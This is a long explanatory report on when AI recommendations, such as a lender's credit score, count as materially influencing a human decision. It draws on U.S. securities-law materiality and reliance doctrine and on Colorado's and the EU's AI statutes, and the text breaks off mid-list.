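# When Does an AI Recommendation Materially Shape a Human Decision?

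## What does it mean for AI advice to shape a human decision?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use software to help their staff make decisions about people. The software produces a credit score, a ranking of job applicants, an estimate of risk or a recommendation, and a member of staff then decides. Many laws attach duties to such advice only if it mattered enough to the decision. "Enough" is hard to define because advice can matter to a decision in several ways.

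In this report, an advisory output is a score, ranking, classification, prediction or recommendation that a system gives to the person who makes the decision. A trigger is a condition that, when met, creates a duty of review or disclosure, or exposure to liability.

A self-employed carpenter applies to borrow $20,000. The lender's system scores his application 41 out of 100, and because the lender's cutoff is 60, the screen shows the word "deny". A loan officer, who has the whole file and the authority to depart from the recommendation, signs a denial. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, uses nearly the same example for what he calls a partly automatic decision, and warns that many of the risks of discrimination are similar whether or not a person makes the final decision.

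The question of whether the system shaped the officer's decision could mean any of five things: whether the output could have influenced her, whether a reasonable officer would have thought it important, whether she used it, whether the outcome would have differed without it, and whether the influence was harmful.

Whether the output could have influenced the loan officer depends on whether it reaches her before she signs and how prominently it appears, which anyone with access to the software can check. Whether it is important depends on how an imagined, reasonable colleague would regard it. This idea comes from securities law, the rules on what companies must tell investors, where a fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Applying that test to a score on a loan officer's screen is an analogy. Capacity to influence and importance overlap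 a good deal, but not entirely. For example, the order in which the screen lists the morning's applications might affect how patiently she reads the last of them, but no reasonable officer would call the order important.

Use, which lawyers call reliance, means that a particular person acted on a piece of information. This is separate from whether the information changed the outcome.

### The same denial, told five ways

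Suppose the score sat behind a tab and the officer never opened it. She read the carpenter's bank statements, saw four months with almost no income, and turned him down. The score played no part in her decision, even though it could have influenced her and a reasonable colleague would have wanted to see it.

In another version, she reads the statements, decides to deny, and only then opens the score, which also supports denial. The score may make her a little surer, but the carpenter would have been denied without it. It still had some capacity to influence her, because she might have gone back to the file if the screen had shown "approve".

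Or she is in a hurry. She opens the score first, sees "deny", and signs without reading the bank statements. If she had read them, she would have denied the loan anyway.

Now suppose she leans towards approval because the carpenter has a signed contract for the coming year. She then sees the 41, changes her mind and denies the application. In this case she used the output, and it changed the result.

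Finally, the lender may have set the system to remove every application under 60 points before the officer starts work. She reviews the remaining files with care and good judgement, but she never sees the carpenter's file because the system has already removed it.

| The officer | Could the output influence the decision? | Would a reasonable officer think it important? | Did she use it? | Would the outcome have differed without it? |
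|---|---|---|---|---|
| never opened the score | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| had already decided | Yes, a little | Yes | Hardly | No |
| stopped reading at the score | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| changed her mind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| saw only the files the system let through | Yes | Yes, if she knew of it | Not knowingly | Yes, if she would have approved |

The lender's records show the same recommendation to deny and the same denial in every version where the file reached the officer. The lender can't tell these officers apart by its agreement rate (the share of decisions that match the advisory output) or its override rate (the share that depart from it). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance only over cases where the person's own view and the system's recommendation differ.

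Influence also comes in degrees. Suppose the officer first puts the chance of repayment at 80%, the system puts it at 40%, and she settles on 60%. She has moved halfway toward the system's estimate. Researchers call this proportion the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between them. An output can influence a judgement without changing the result, as it does here, because 60% is still high enough for her to approve the carpenter's loan.

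### Influence that never looks like advice

The filtered files are harder to classify, because the officer received no advice about the carpenter, yet the system settled his application. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, point out that automation at an early stage can foreclose later outcomes despite human input, and that a process with adequate human input in general may still leave some people with none. The carpenter had none, even though the lender could truthfully report that an officer signs every loan it makes.

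How much this matters depends on what the sorting is for. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a study of migration and asylum offices, Palmiotto (2024) separates systems that assign cases to staff from systems that mark people as suspects. At the lender, a system that assigns cases might send a complicated application to a senior officer. One that marks suspects might flag the carpenter for possible fraud, so that someone rings his customers to ask whether his invoices are real. Although neither system decides the loan, Palmiotto doubts that even case assignment is harmless and compares it with hospital triage, where the wrong colour code can put an urgent patient at serious risk.

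An algorithm can also shape a decision more subtly, by selecting which details in a file a person sees. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models a decision maker who sees only the selected details, such as a hiring manager who reads the highlighted parts of an application. The model assumes that the designer and the manager want the same thing, so this kind of influence can occur without a bad motive. An officer who sees the carpenter's four months of low income but not his contract will probably deny the loan, and she'll regard the judgement as her own.

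An officer's judgement may not be entirely her own even when she doesn't open the score. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who forms a judgement independently of a system from one who forms it through the system. Their test is whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by other means. One of their less clear-cut examples is an analyst whose intuitions come partly from long exposure to a predictive model. Similarly, an officer who has read scores every day for five years may have learned to judge irregular income the way the system scores it. Several thousand earlier outputs would then influence her decision today, even though she hasn't seen the current one. A trigger that is applied to one decision at a time will miss this influence.

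In the same paper, Baum and Laux call a person a gate if a decision can't take effect until that person approves it. A gate is a necessary link in the chain, however routine the approval. The officer is a gate in each version where the file reaches her, including the one where she signs without reading. Her signature establishes that the denial needed her approval, but not whether it needed her judgement or how much the output contributed.

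### What "without it" means

Under the but-for test, something is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law, and it appeals because it identifies what made a difference.

Under the but-for test, the answer is no for both the officer who had already decided and the one who stopped reading at the score. That seems wrong, because the first decided from her own reading before she saw the score, while the second relied on the score and never finished the reading that would have led her to the same decision. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one sufficient cause operates and keeps another from operating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that courts depart from the but-for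 test in such cases and hold liable the person behind the cause that operated, not the person behind the one it pre-empted. Those doctrines concern people whose acts cause harm, so they don't fit neatly when the causes are a score and an officer's own reasons. Still, they suggest that whether she used the score can be a separate legal question, even if she would have made the same decision without it.

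Whether an output shaped a decision also depends on what we imagine in its place. Without any score, the officer would have decided alone. With a correct score, she might have seen 72 and approved. Without cheap scoring, the lender might not offer small loans to carpenters. The first comparison is the relevant one for a complaint that the lender used a score, and the second for a complaint that the score was faulty.

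### When the influence is harmful

An output that changes a decision may make it better or worse. The officer who changed her mind because of the score may have saved the carpenter from defaulting and losing his van, or she may have refused him a loan that he would have repaid without trouble and should have had.

On the most common account of harm, as *Counterfactual harm* (2022) sets it out, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This account also has trouble with pre-emption. If a second check would have rejected the carpenter the next morning for an equally bad reason, the score left him no worse off, but it would be strange to say that it did him no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes such counterexamples as apparently fatal, though it notes that no rival account has caught on. But *Counterfactual harm* holds that a formal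 analysis of causes can resolve them.

Some influence is objectionable whatever it leads to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of chatbots, separates harm in the process, where someone deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason, from harm in the outcome, where the person's changed belief or behaviour goes against their own interests. An ordinary credit score isn't manipulation, but a screen that the lender designed to frighten officers out of approving loans might be, even if every denial was sound.

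In lending, though, that account of outcome harm identifies the wrong person, because the system influences the officer while the carpenter bears the result. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) similarly criticises research on human control of AI for usually focusing on the professional using the system and neglecting the person being judged. An officer can have good reasons to follow a score and still pass its error on to someone who never saw the score.

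### What a law can attach, and why it needs a threshold

Once an AI output influences a decision enough, a law can require someone with authority to change the result to review the decision or the system behind it. It can also require the lender to tell the carpenter that a system took part, and perhaps what it produced. Or it can make the lender, or the firm that built the system, liable for his loss.

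Notice, review and claims for damages happen at different times. A notice sent when the carpenter applies can't depend on whether the officer later opens the score. Review can happen before the denial takes effect or after the carpenter complains. A claim for damages comes after a particular loss, which someone has to trace to a cause.

Several statutes use the term "material influence" for an output that counted enough in a decision to bring legal duties, though they define it differently. Some threshold is necessary to exclude factors too small for the law to count, which lawyers call de minimis. Software is involved in nearly everything the officer does, from working out monthly repayments to checking postcodes. If every such program required a notice, the carpenter would receive a stack of them and couldn't tell which one concerned the reason his application failed. Reviewers would have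 much the same problem.

If the threshold is set too high, a person's signature is enough to remove the duty. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that when a law covers only decisions made solely by machine, any nominal human involvement avoids it, at least on a literal reading. This gives organisations a reason to add a person who merely approves. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) finds the same incentive for firms in British data law. The phrase "human in the loop" helps such arrangements pass as safe. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare indiscriminate use of the phrase to greenwashing, because it presents a system in the best light without showing what the person does.

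A person who reviews an AI recommendation may contribute very little to the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius mentions reviewers who lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case, and others who follow the computer because it lightens their own responsibility. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. Green describes two forms of the resulting error. An officer might miss a forged payslip because the system raised no alert, or deny a sound application because the system recommended denial, despite contrary evidence in the file.

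This doesn't mean that influence is a fault the law should eliminate. The lender bought the system to change some decisions, and as Green also observes, there is no reason to use an algorithm that is only allowed to confirm what people would have decided anyway.

A law triggered by actual influence is hard to apply because most of the evidence is in the officer's head. Lawmakers could address this with a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the law draws from stated facts unless the other side disproves it. If the screen showed "deny" before the officer signed a denial, the law could presume that the output influenced her. The lender would then have to disprove this, for example with a log showing that she never opened the tab.

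## How does securities law decide that information is material?

American courts have dealt with a similar problem of proof in securities law for decades. When a company tells its shareholders something false or leaves something out, thousands of people may then vote or trade, and nobody can find out what each of them was thinking or be sure what they would have done with the truth. Judges therefore treat materiality and reliance as separate questions, and often presume that investors relied on information that was material.

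### Why "might" became "would"

The leading case arose from a takeover. In February 1969 National Industries bought 34% of the voting shares in TSC Industries, and five National nominees joined TSC's board. That October the board approved a plan to sell all of TSC's assets to National in exchange for National shares and warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price. The two companies recommended the deal in a proxy statement, the document companies send shareholders when asking for their votes, and the shareholders approved it. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, claiming that the statement had left out facts about National's control of TSC and about how good the terms were.

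Federal rules prohibit proxy statements that mislead shareholders by omitting a material fact. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to think it important when deciding how to vote. The court of appeals had used a broader test, which included every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. Under the Supreme Court's equivalent wording, there must be a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen the missing fact as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information.

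The Court changed the verb because it worried about how companies would respond to a low threshold. If a company can be liable for leaving out a trivial fact, its managers have a reason to disclose everything, and they may "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The carpenter with his stack of notices would be in the same position as those shareholders.

But under *TSC*, a missing fact can be material without proof that it would have changed a reasonable shareholder's vote. It is enough that the fact would probably have had "actual significance" in that shareholder's deliberations. A federal appeals court had earlier approved a stricter test for contested elections, close to the but-for test, under which a misstatement was material if it may have led a shareholder to vote one way when he would otherwise have voted the other.

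The Court conceded that a judge should ideally determine whether fully informed shareholders would have approved the deal, but no one can establish that with certainty after the vote. It gave shareholders the benefit of the doubt because managers control what goes into a proxy statement and the rule exists to prevent omissions. It had already held in *Mills v. Electric Auto-Lite* (1970) that shareholders who prove a material defect need only show that the request for their votes was an "essential link" in completing the deal, not that the defect itself changed the result.

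By the same reasoning, someone challenging the carpenter's score would have to show that the lender's process ran through the scoring system and that a reasonable officer would have thought a 41 important, but not that the 41 determined the decision. Materiality alone therefore can't distinguish the officer who changed her mind from the one who never opened the tab.

A fact's significance also depends on what people already know. TSC's proxy statement didn't mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. It did say prominently that National owned 34% of the shares and that National's nominees held five of the ten board seats, and it listed the positions those five held at National. Given these disclosures, the Court couldn't call the omitted chairmanship so obviously important that reasonable minds could not differ. The Court said that if the statement had left out the 34% stake and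 the nominees, the omission would have been material as a matter of law, with no need for a trial on the point.

The materiality of a score on an officer's screen would vary in the same way. A score of 41 adds little to a file with a year of bank statements and a full credit history, but it may be most of what the officer has if the file contains only an application form. The same output could be material for one applicant but not another, which is awkward for a lender that wants to decide in advance when to send notices.

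### Weighing an event that may never happen

Investors often have to price events that may not happen. From September 1976, representatives of Combustion Engineering discussed a merger with the directors and officers of Basic Incorporated. During 1977 and 1978, Basic made three public statements denying that it was negotiating a merger or that it knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978, its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Investors who had sold in the meantime sued under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud.

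In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the *TSC* standard for these cases and explained how to apply it to an uncertain event. The fact-finder balances the probability that the event will happen against its magnitude for the company. For a possible merger, board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations help show how probable the deal is, while the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price help show its magnitude.

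Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and there is a 20% chance of a merger that would raise the price by 30%. Weighted by its probability, the merger is worth 0.20 × 30% = 6%, or $6 a share. The company also has a 98% chance of renewing a supply contract, which would raise the price by 0.5%. The renewal is worth 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.49%, or 49 cents a share. By this measure, the merger is about twelve times as important as the renewal, even though it probably won't happen.

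The multiplication is only an illustration. The Court spoke of balancing and set no numerical cut-off for materiality. If the chance of the merger fell to 1%, its weighted effect would be 0.3%, less than the contract's, but a court could still find the talks material on the facts. The Court agreed with an earlier opinion by Judge Friendly, who thought that news of a merger could become material unusually early for a small company, because being bought out ends the company's existence and is the most important event that can happen to it.

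For an advisory output, the nearest equivalent would weigh both the chance that the output changes the decision and what is at stake for the person affected. A score that causes one applicant in fifty to lose a $20,000 loan could matter more than one that nearly always moves the first repayment by a day. This stretches the idea, because the probability in *Basic* is the chance that an event will happen, not the chance that information about it will influence anyone.

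### Resistance to bright lines

The Court rejected a rule, proposed by Basic's lawyers, that merger talks become material only when the two sides have agreed on price and structure. The lawyers argued that this rule would spare investors false hopes about talks that may collapse, protect secrecy, and be easy to follow. On false hopes, the Court quoted another court's remark that the argument "assumes that investors are nitwits". It said that secrecy might affect when a company has to disclose information, but not how important the information is. It also said that a rule that makes one fact always decisive will treat too much or too little information as material. For similar reasons, it rejected the court of appeals' view that talks become material simply because a company denies them.

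Under a common rule of thumb, accountants treated an error of less than 5% in a company's accounts as immaterial unless there were egregious circumstances, such as self-dealing by senior managers. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), says that if a company has overstated its net income by 4%, its managers and auditor may not simply assume that the error is immaterial. They may use a percentage as a first step, but they must also consider the circumstances. The bulletin describes how SEC staff apply the law and is not a Commission rule.

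The staff listed circumstances in which a small error may well be material, such as when it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, keeps the company within the terms of its loans, or triggers a bonus for its managers. In most of these cases, a small amount moves a figure past a threshold that people act on. With the lender's cutoff of 60, a one-point error makes no difference to an applicant whose correct score is 41, but it can turn "approve" into "deny" for one whose correct score is 60.

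Companies must also consider errors both individually and together. The same precaution would be sensible for software, because an officer who sees a low score, a red banner and a fraud flag might dismiss any one of them but defer to all three combined.

Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts told the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee that the bulletin, then in its 25th year, had fared well. One of them, former SEC chief accountant Lynn Turner, was the bulletin's architect and therefore not a neutral judge. The bulletin's flexibility has also helped companies. Managers often argue that an error well above 5% is immaterial because earnings were unusually low that year, and SEC staff tend to defer to them.

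The Supreme Court also refused to make statistical significance a requirement for materiality. Investors sued Matrixx Initiatives, which sold Zicam, a cold remedy that they said made up about 70% of its sales. They alleged that doctors had been telling the company since 1999 that some users were losing their sense of smell, and that by September 2003 one doctor had seen ten such patients. Matrixx didn't tell investors about these reports. In October 2003 it told them that it expected revenue to rise by more than 50%, and in January 2004 it raised the forecast to 80%. At the end of that month a news agency reported that the Food and Drug Administration was looking into the complaints, and the shares fell about 12%, from $13.55 to $11.97.

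In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), Matrixx argued that the reports of adverse events at issue couldn't be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The U.S. Supreme Court held that no bright-line rule could settle the question and let the case go ahead. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*, the Court reasoned that doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor may too. But in passages quoted by the National Law Review, the Court noted that there were nearly 500,000 reports of adverse events in 2009 alone, and it required "something more" than the existence of reports. The source, content or context of the reports can meet that requirement.

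Because the test is so flexible, a company often can't know beforehand whether a fact is material. A large company with securities lawyers can manage that uncertainty, but it would be harder for a small lender deciding whether to send the carpenter a notice.

### When the information is an opinion

A recommendation to deny a loan seems more like an opinion than a fact, and the reader can't see its basis. The Supreme Court considered opinions in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about the documents that companies file when they offer securities to the public. An opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). It can still create liability if the company didn't sincerely hold it. It can also create liability if the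 company left out material facts about what it had looked into or knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement. For example, a company that says it believes its contracts are lawful might mislead investors if it had never asked a lawyer.

*TSC* had already involved a dispute of this kind. The proxy statement reported that an investment bank thought the deal fair to TSC's shareholders, partly because they would receive a "substantial premium" over the market price. At the prices printed in the statement, the premium on TSC's ordinary shares was 22%. The statement didn't disclose that the bank had valued National's warrants at about $3.50 each, rather than the printed price of $5.25. At the bank's valuation, the premium was 2%. The companies replied that the premium should be measured against share prices in early October, before news of the deal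 had pushed TSC's shares up, which made it 14%. The Supreme Court left that dispute for trial, but it wouldn't assume that shareholders look only at the "bottom line" of an opinion and ignore the considerations behind it.

A loan officer who sees "deny" may reasonably suppose that the system used the carpenter's current income. If it used a three-year-old tax return, she would want to know, because that fact concerns the basis of the recommendation. *Omnicare*'s reasoning about the undisclosed basis of an opinion applies here, at least by analogy. It would support a duty to tell the officer what went into the score, which is different from a duty to tell the carpenter that a score existed. *Omnicare*'s reasoning about sincerity doesn't apply, because a scoring system has no beliefs.

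### Proving that anyone relied on it

Materiality is only one part of a claim. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014) (*Halliburton II*), investors seeking damages under Rule 10b-5 must prove a material misstatement or omission, a guilty state of mind, a connection with buying or selling securities, reliance, economic loss, and a causal link between the misstatement and the loss. The traditional way to prove reliance is to show that the investor knew of the company's statement and traded because of it.

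Reliance is hard to prove when the company said nothing. In *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that an investor can recover without positive proof of reliance if the defendant withheld a material fact that it had a duty to disclose. The Court described material facts as ones that a reasonable investor "might have considered" important. It rejected that wording four years later in *TSC*, explaining that the earlier phrase had only given a "sense" of the idea.

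The carpenter's filtered application raises a similar difficulty. The officer never knew that the system had removed his file, so she couldn't say what she would have done with it. If a court required her to testify about that, she would have to make up an answer. Under the approach in *Affiliated Ute*, the court wouldn't need her testimony. If the missing information was important, the court would presume that its absence affected her decision.

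False statements needed a different solution, because most people who trade shares on an exchange never read what the company said. In *Basic* the Court accepted a theory called fraud on the market. In a well-developed market, professional traders trade on public information about a company, which moves its share price. A false statement therefore affects the price, and an investor who trades at that price relies on the statement indirectly, even if he has never heard of it.

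*Halliburton II* divides the presumption of reliance into two presumptions. If investors show that a misstatement was public and material, and that the shares traded in a generally efficient market, the court presumes that the misstatement affected the price. If they also show that they traded at the market price between the misstatement and the correction, the court presumes that they relied on the misstatement. These presumptions also make class actions possible, because without them each investor would have to prove reliance separately, and the individual questions would outweigh the common ones.

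The company can rebut either presumption. It might show that the traders who set the price already knew the truth, so the false statement didn't affect the price. Or it might show that the statement didn't affect a particular investor's decision. The Court's example was someone who thought the denials were false and the shares too cheap, but sold anyway for unrelated reasons, such as political pressure to divest from certain businesses. This investor resembles the officer who made up her mind before she opened the score.

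The presumption rests on the fact that professional traders are paid to read announcements and act on them. That basis doesn't carry over from a market to a single loan officer. There may be good reason to presume that she took account of a score on her screen, but it would have to come from evidence about how officers treat scores and how the lender's process works.

### Measuring whether the price moved

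Lawyers on both sides use event studies to argue about price. An event study estimates how much of a share's movement on a given day was out of the ordinary. The analyst first takes a period without the event, often several months of trading, and works out how the share usually moves with the market. The abnormal return is whatever that relationship can't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

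Here a is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and b measures how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2. On the day the company admits that an earlier statement was false, the market falls by 1% and the share falls by 6%. The expected return is 1.2 × −1% = −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −4.8%.

The analyst then compares this abnormal fall with the share's usual unexplained daily movements. If those have a standard deviation of 2%, a fall of 4.8% is 2.4 standard deviations, more than the 1.96 that analysts conventionally require for significance at the 5% level. An abnormal fall of 1% would be only half a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from normal movement, even though 1% of a $10 billion company is $100 million. Other news about the company on the same day, such as a factory fire, can also distort the result, because the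 calculation removes only the effect of the market.

In *Halliburton II*, the company wanted to show, before the court allowed a class action, that its alleged misstatements hadn't affected its stock price. The lower courts refused, because they let companies use price evidence at that stage only to dispute whether the market was efficient, not to show that a particular misstatement had no effect on the price. The Supreme Court found this bizarre. A company might submit a study of six events, including the alleged misstatement, and prove that the misstatement didn't affect the price, yet the class action would go ahead on a theory that depended on such an effect. The Court held that companies should be able to present direct evidence that the price wasn't affected, because market efficiency is only an indirect sign that it was.

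The Goldman Sachs case was harder because investors claimed that false statements had kept the share price high, not that they had raised it. Such a statement may not move the price on the day a company makes it, so analysts look for a fall when the truth comes out and infer that the statement had been keeping the price up. That inference is weaker when the statement was vague and the later news was specific. Goldman's statements about how it handled conflicts of interest were general.

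The Supreme Court held in 2021 that courts should consider such vagueness as evidence on price impact. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Goldman Sachs Group Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021) reports that the Court also held that the company must persuade the court that its misstatement more likely than not had no effect on the price. The court of appeals then set aside the class certification it had earlier upheld, according to Justia's *Arkansas Teacher Retirement System v. Goldman Sachs Group, Inc.* (2021).

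The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Event studies are often inconclusive because share prices are noisy, and a company that can show only that no effect was detectable hasn't shown that there was none. A lender would face the same difficulty if the law presumed that its scores influenced its officers. An analysis of forty decisions that found no significant effect would be much weaker evidence than a log showing that an officer never opened the tab containing the score.

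### Do judges know what investors care about?

Some Supreme Court justices have criticized the economic assumptions behind *Basic*. Justice White, who dissented from part of the decision, pointed out that the courts have no staff economists and cannot test market studies. He also thought it odd to presume that investors trust the market price as a measure of value, since many trade because they think the price is wrong. In *Halliburton II*, Justice Thomas, joined by two others, wanted to overrule *Basic*, which he said rested on "nascent economic theory and naked intuitions about investment behavior".

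The majority in 2014 replied that the presumption relies on very little economic theory. It assumes only that market professionals generally consider most important public statements about a company, and so affect its share price. Even leading critics of efficient-market theory accept that public information generally affects prices. Investors who think a share is undervalued expect the price to reflect the facts eventually, and they use today's price to judge how far it has to rise. The company can prove that the assumption is wrong in a particular case.

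This is a good answer to both justices' objection, which was about reliance. Justice White accepted the *TSC* standard of materiality. But one could make the same complaint about the reasonable investor, and the answer is weaker there. A company can use price data to rebut a presumption about the price, but it can't rebut a jury's picture of a reasonable investor so directly, because the standard doesn't predict what any actual person would do. The SEC staff say that a share's past reactions to similar news may offer some guidance, but they adopt the view of accounting standard-setters that market reaction alone is "too blunt an instrument to be depended on".

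As a safeguard, the Court in *TSC* left most of these judgements to whoever decides the facts at trial, usually a jury. Jurors may have a fair sense of what a shareholder would want to know about a takeover, but they may have less idea of what sways a loan officer on her ninetieth file of the day, which even she may not know.

### From investors to a loan officer

Recent work applying materiality to AI, by Strauss and co-authors in October 2025 and the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee in December 2025, concerns what companies tell investors, not whether one recommendation shaped one decision. A reasonable investor would want to know if the lender's scoring system had begun to approve borrowers who default, but would have no reason to care about the carpenter's $20,000. At a very large bank, a system could determine the outcome of his application without visibly affecting the bank's profits.

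The analogy between these cases and a score on an officer's screen also needs some adjustment. In *TSC*, the Court considered how adding an omitted fact would have changed the total mix of information, whereas with a score one has to imagine removing it. Securities law also uses materiality to filter false and misleading statements, and a company isn't liable for fraud because it said something important and true. But an accurate credit score can still be important enough that the carpenter should hear about it. A legislature that borrowed the word "material" for AI advice would have to say whether it was also borrowing the requirement of falsehood.

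An investor who relies on a false statement is usually the one who loses money, and he can testify about what he read and why he sold. At the lender, the officer relies on the score but the carpenter bears the loss. The carpenter doesn't know what was on her screen, and the lender keeps the logs. In *TSC* the Court resolved doubts in favour of shareholders partly because managers controlled what went into the proxy statement. The carpenter has a stronger claim to the benefit of the doubt, because the shareholders had at least received a document they could read.

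## How do Colorado and the EU define material influence?

Colorado and the European Union both use the phrase "materially influence" in their laws on AI. Unlike securities law, neither requires the information to be false or misleading, so an accurate credit score can count. Colorado's law uses the phrase to describe the part an AI output played in a decision about a person, while in the EU's law it helps determine whether a product counts as "high-risk" before anyone uses it.

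### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

In 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205 to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in important decisions. The law blog Byte Back (2026) calls it the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It gave developers of high-risk systems and the organisations using them a duty of reasonable care. The duty applied if the system was a "substantial factor" in the decision. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, the system only had to assist with the decision and be capable of altering it. A score that the carpenter's loan officer read before deciding would nearly always qualify, whether or not it changed her mind.

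Colorado never put that act into practice. Governor Jared Polis convened a working group to address objections to it. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026, and the think tank FPF (the Future of Privacy Forum) reports that the legislature included several of the group's revisions. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*, the replacement drops the duty of reasonable care and the mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Most of the remaining duties are to tell people how a system affected a decision and to reconsider the decision if they ask. From 1 January 2027, the new act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, with partial exemptions for insurers and health-care organisations.

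Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an output materially influences a decision only if it was used as a more than de minimis factor in making that decision. The output must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made. Mondaq considers this a higher bar than the 2024 test, which required only that an output be able to alter a decision.

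How much higher depends on what "affects the outcome" means. On a strict reading, it is the but-for test. On a broader reading, scoring or ranking a person is itself a way to affect an outcome, because the statute lists it as an example. The two readings give different results for the officer who saw "deny" and stopped reading. The carpenter would have lost the loan anyway, but the score changed how the officer made the decision. The broader reading fits the statutory list better, since the list ends with changes to how a decision is made. But if every score affects the outcome by definition, the second requirement adds very little to the first, which favours the strict reading.

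### What the law leaves out

"Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" never count as material influence. The act also excludes calculators, spell-checkers, databases, and spreadsheets that require human analysis and use no machine learning. It therefore imposes no duties for the program that calculates the carpenter's monthly repayments.

Another exclusion covers tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A related provision excludes cases where a system summarises or organises information, unless it also produces a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result.

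Summaries will be hard to classify under this distinction. Suppose software reduces the carpenter's file to half a page that mentions his four months of low income but not his contract for the coming year. In its August 2026 proposals, the attorney general's office defined an inference as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion that the system reaches. Calling the carpenter "financially unstable" would be an inference under that definition, but leaving out the contract might not be, even though the omission could hurt his loan application more.

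### What happens once the output counts

A lender has to tell the carpenter before it uses a system that materially influences its decisions about him, and a prominent public notice is enough. Because the notice comes before the decision, the lender has to predict whether the system's output will materially influence it.

If the decision goes against him, the lender has thirty days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the role the system played in it. The lender must also explain how he can find out more, including the name of the system and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. A notice that lenders already send under federal credit law meets this requirement if it contains the information Colorado requires.

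The carpenter can then ask to correct his personal data, such as a wrong income figure, but not the score itself. He can also ask to have a person reconsider the decision, where commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the act gives the carpenter no new right to sue.

The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, such as the bank statements, and must not default to the system's output. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* went further. Where feasible, the reviewer would be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did, and no automated decision-making technology could assist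 with the review.

One example in that draft is hard to reconcile with the statute. A shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and she asks for a human review. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the card's minimum, but doesn't look at the underlying evidence. The customer still wouldn't know whether applying the rule was sensible in her case.

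The draft also says that a lender breaks the law if it can't explain how its system materially influenced a decision. An employer, for example, might tell an unsuccessful applicant that the system's score carried the same weight as the interviewers' scores. This is easy to explain if the employer adds the scores using a formula. But if a manager looks at the score and then decides, both she and the employer may not know how much weight she gave it.

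### Two versions of "de minimis"

The statute doesn't define a de minimis factor, but it lets the attorney general clarify material influence with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. On 11 August 2026 his office published two possible standards in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public which to adopt.

Under Standard 1, an output is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome was trifling, trivial or incidental. An employer can't establish this just by showing that other factors mattered more. Relevant considerations include whether the decision-maker saw the output first, whether she saw the primary evidence or only the output, and whether her judgement was independent of the output.

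Under Standard 2, an output is de minimis if it wasn't a "substantial factor" in the decision. It may not be a substantial factor if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. The considerations are mostly about the person making the decision and the other information in the file: whether she analysed that information, whether it pointed to the same result, whether she understood the subject, and whether she had authority to decide.

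The phrase "substantial factor" is confusing because it comes from the repealed act, where it set a low threshold, but Standard 2 uses it for a higher one.

Both standards use the same rebuttable presumption. The law would presume material influence if the system produced a score, recommendation or similar output, or narrowed the options, and three further facts were true:

- the output concerned the person whom the decision was about;
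- the decision maker reviewed it before or while deciding, or the system used it to screen what she would see;
- it was consistent with the outcome.

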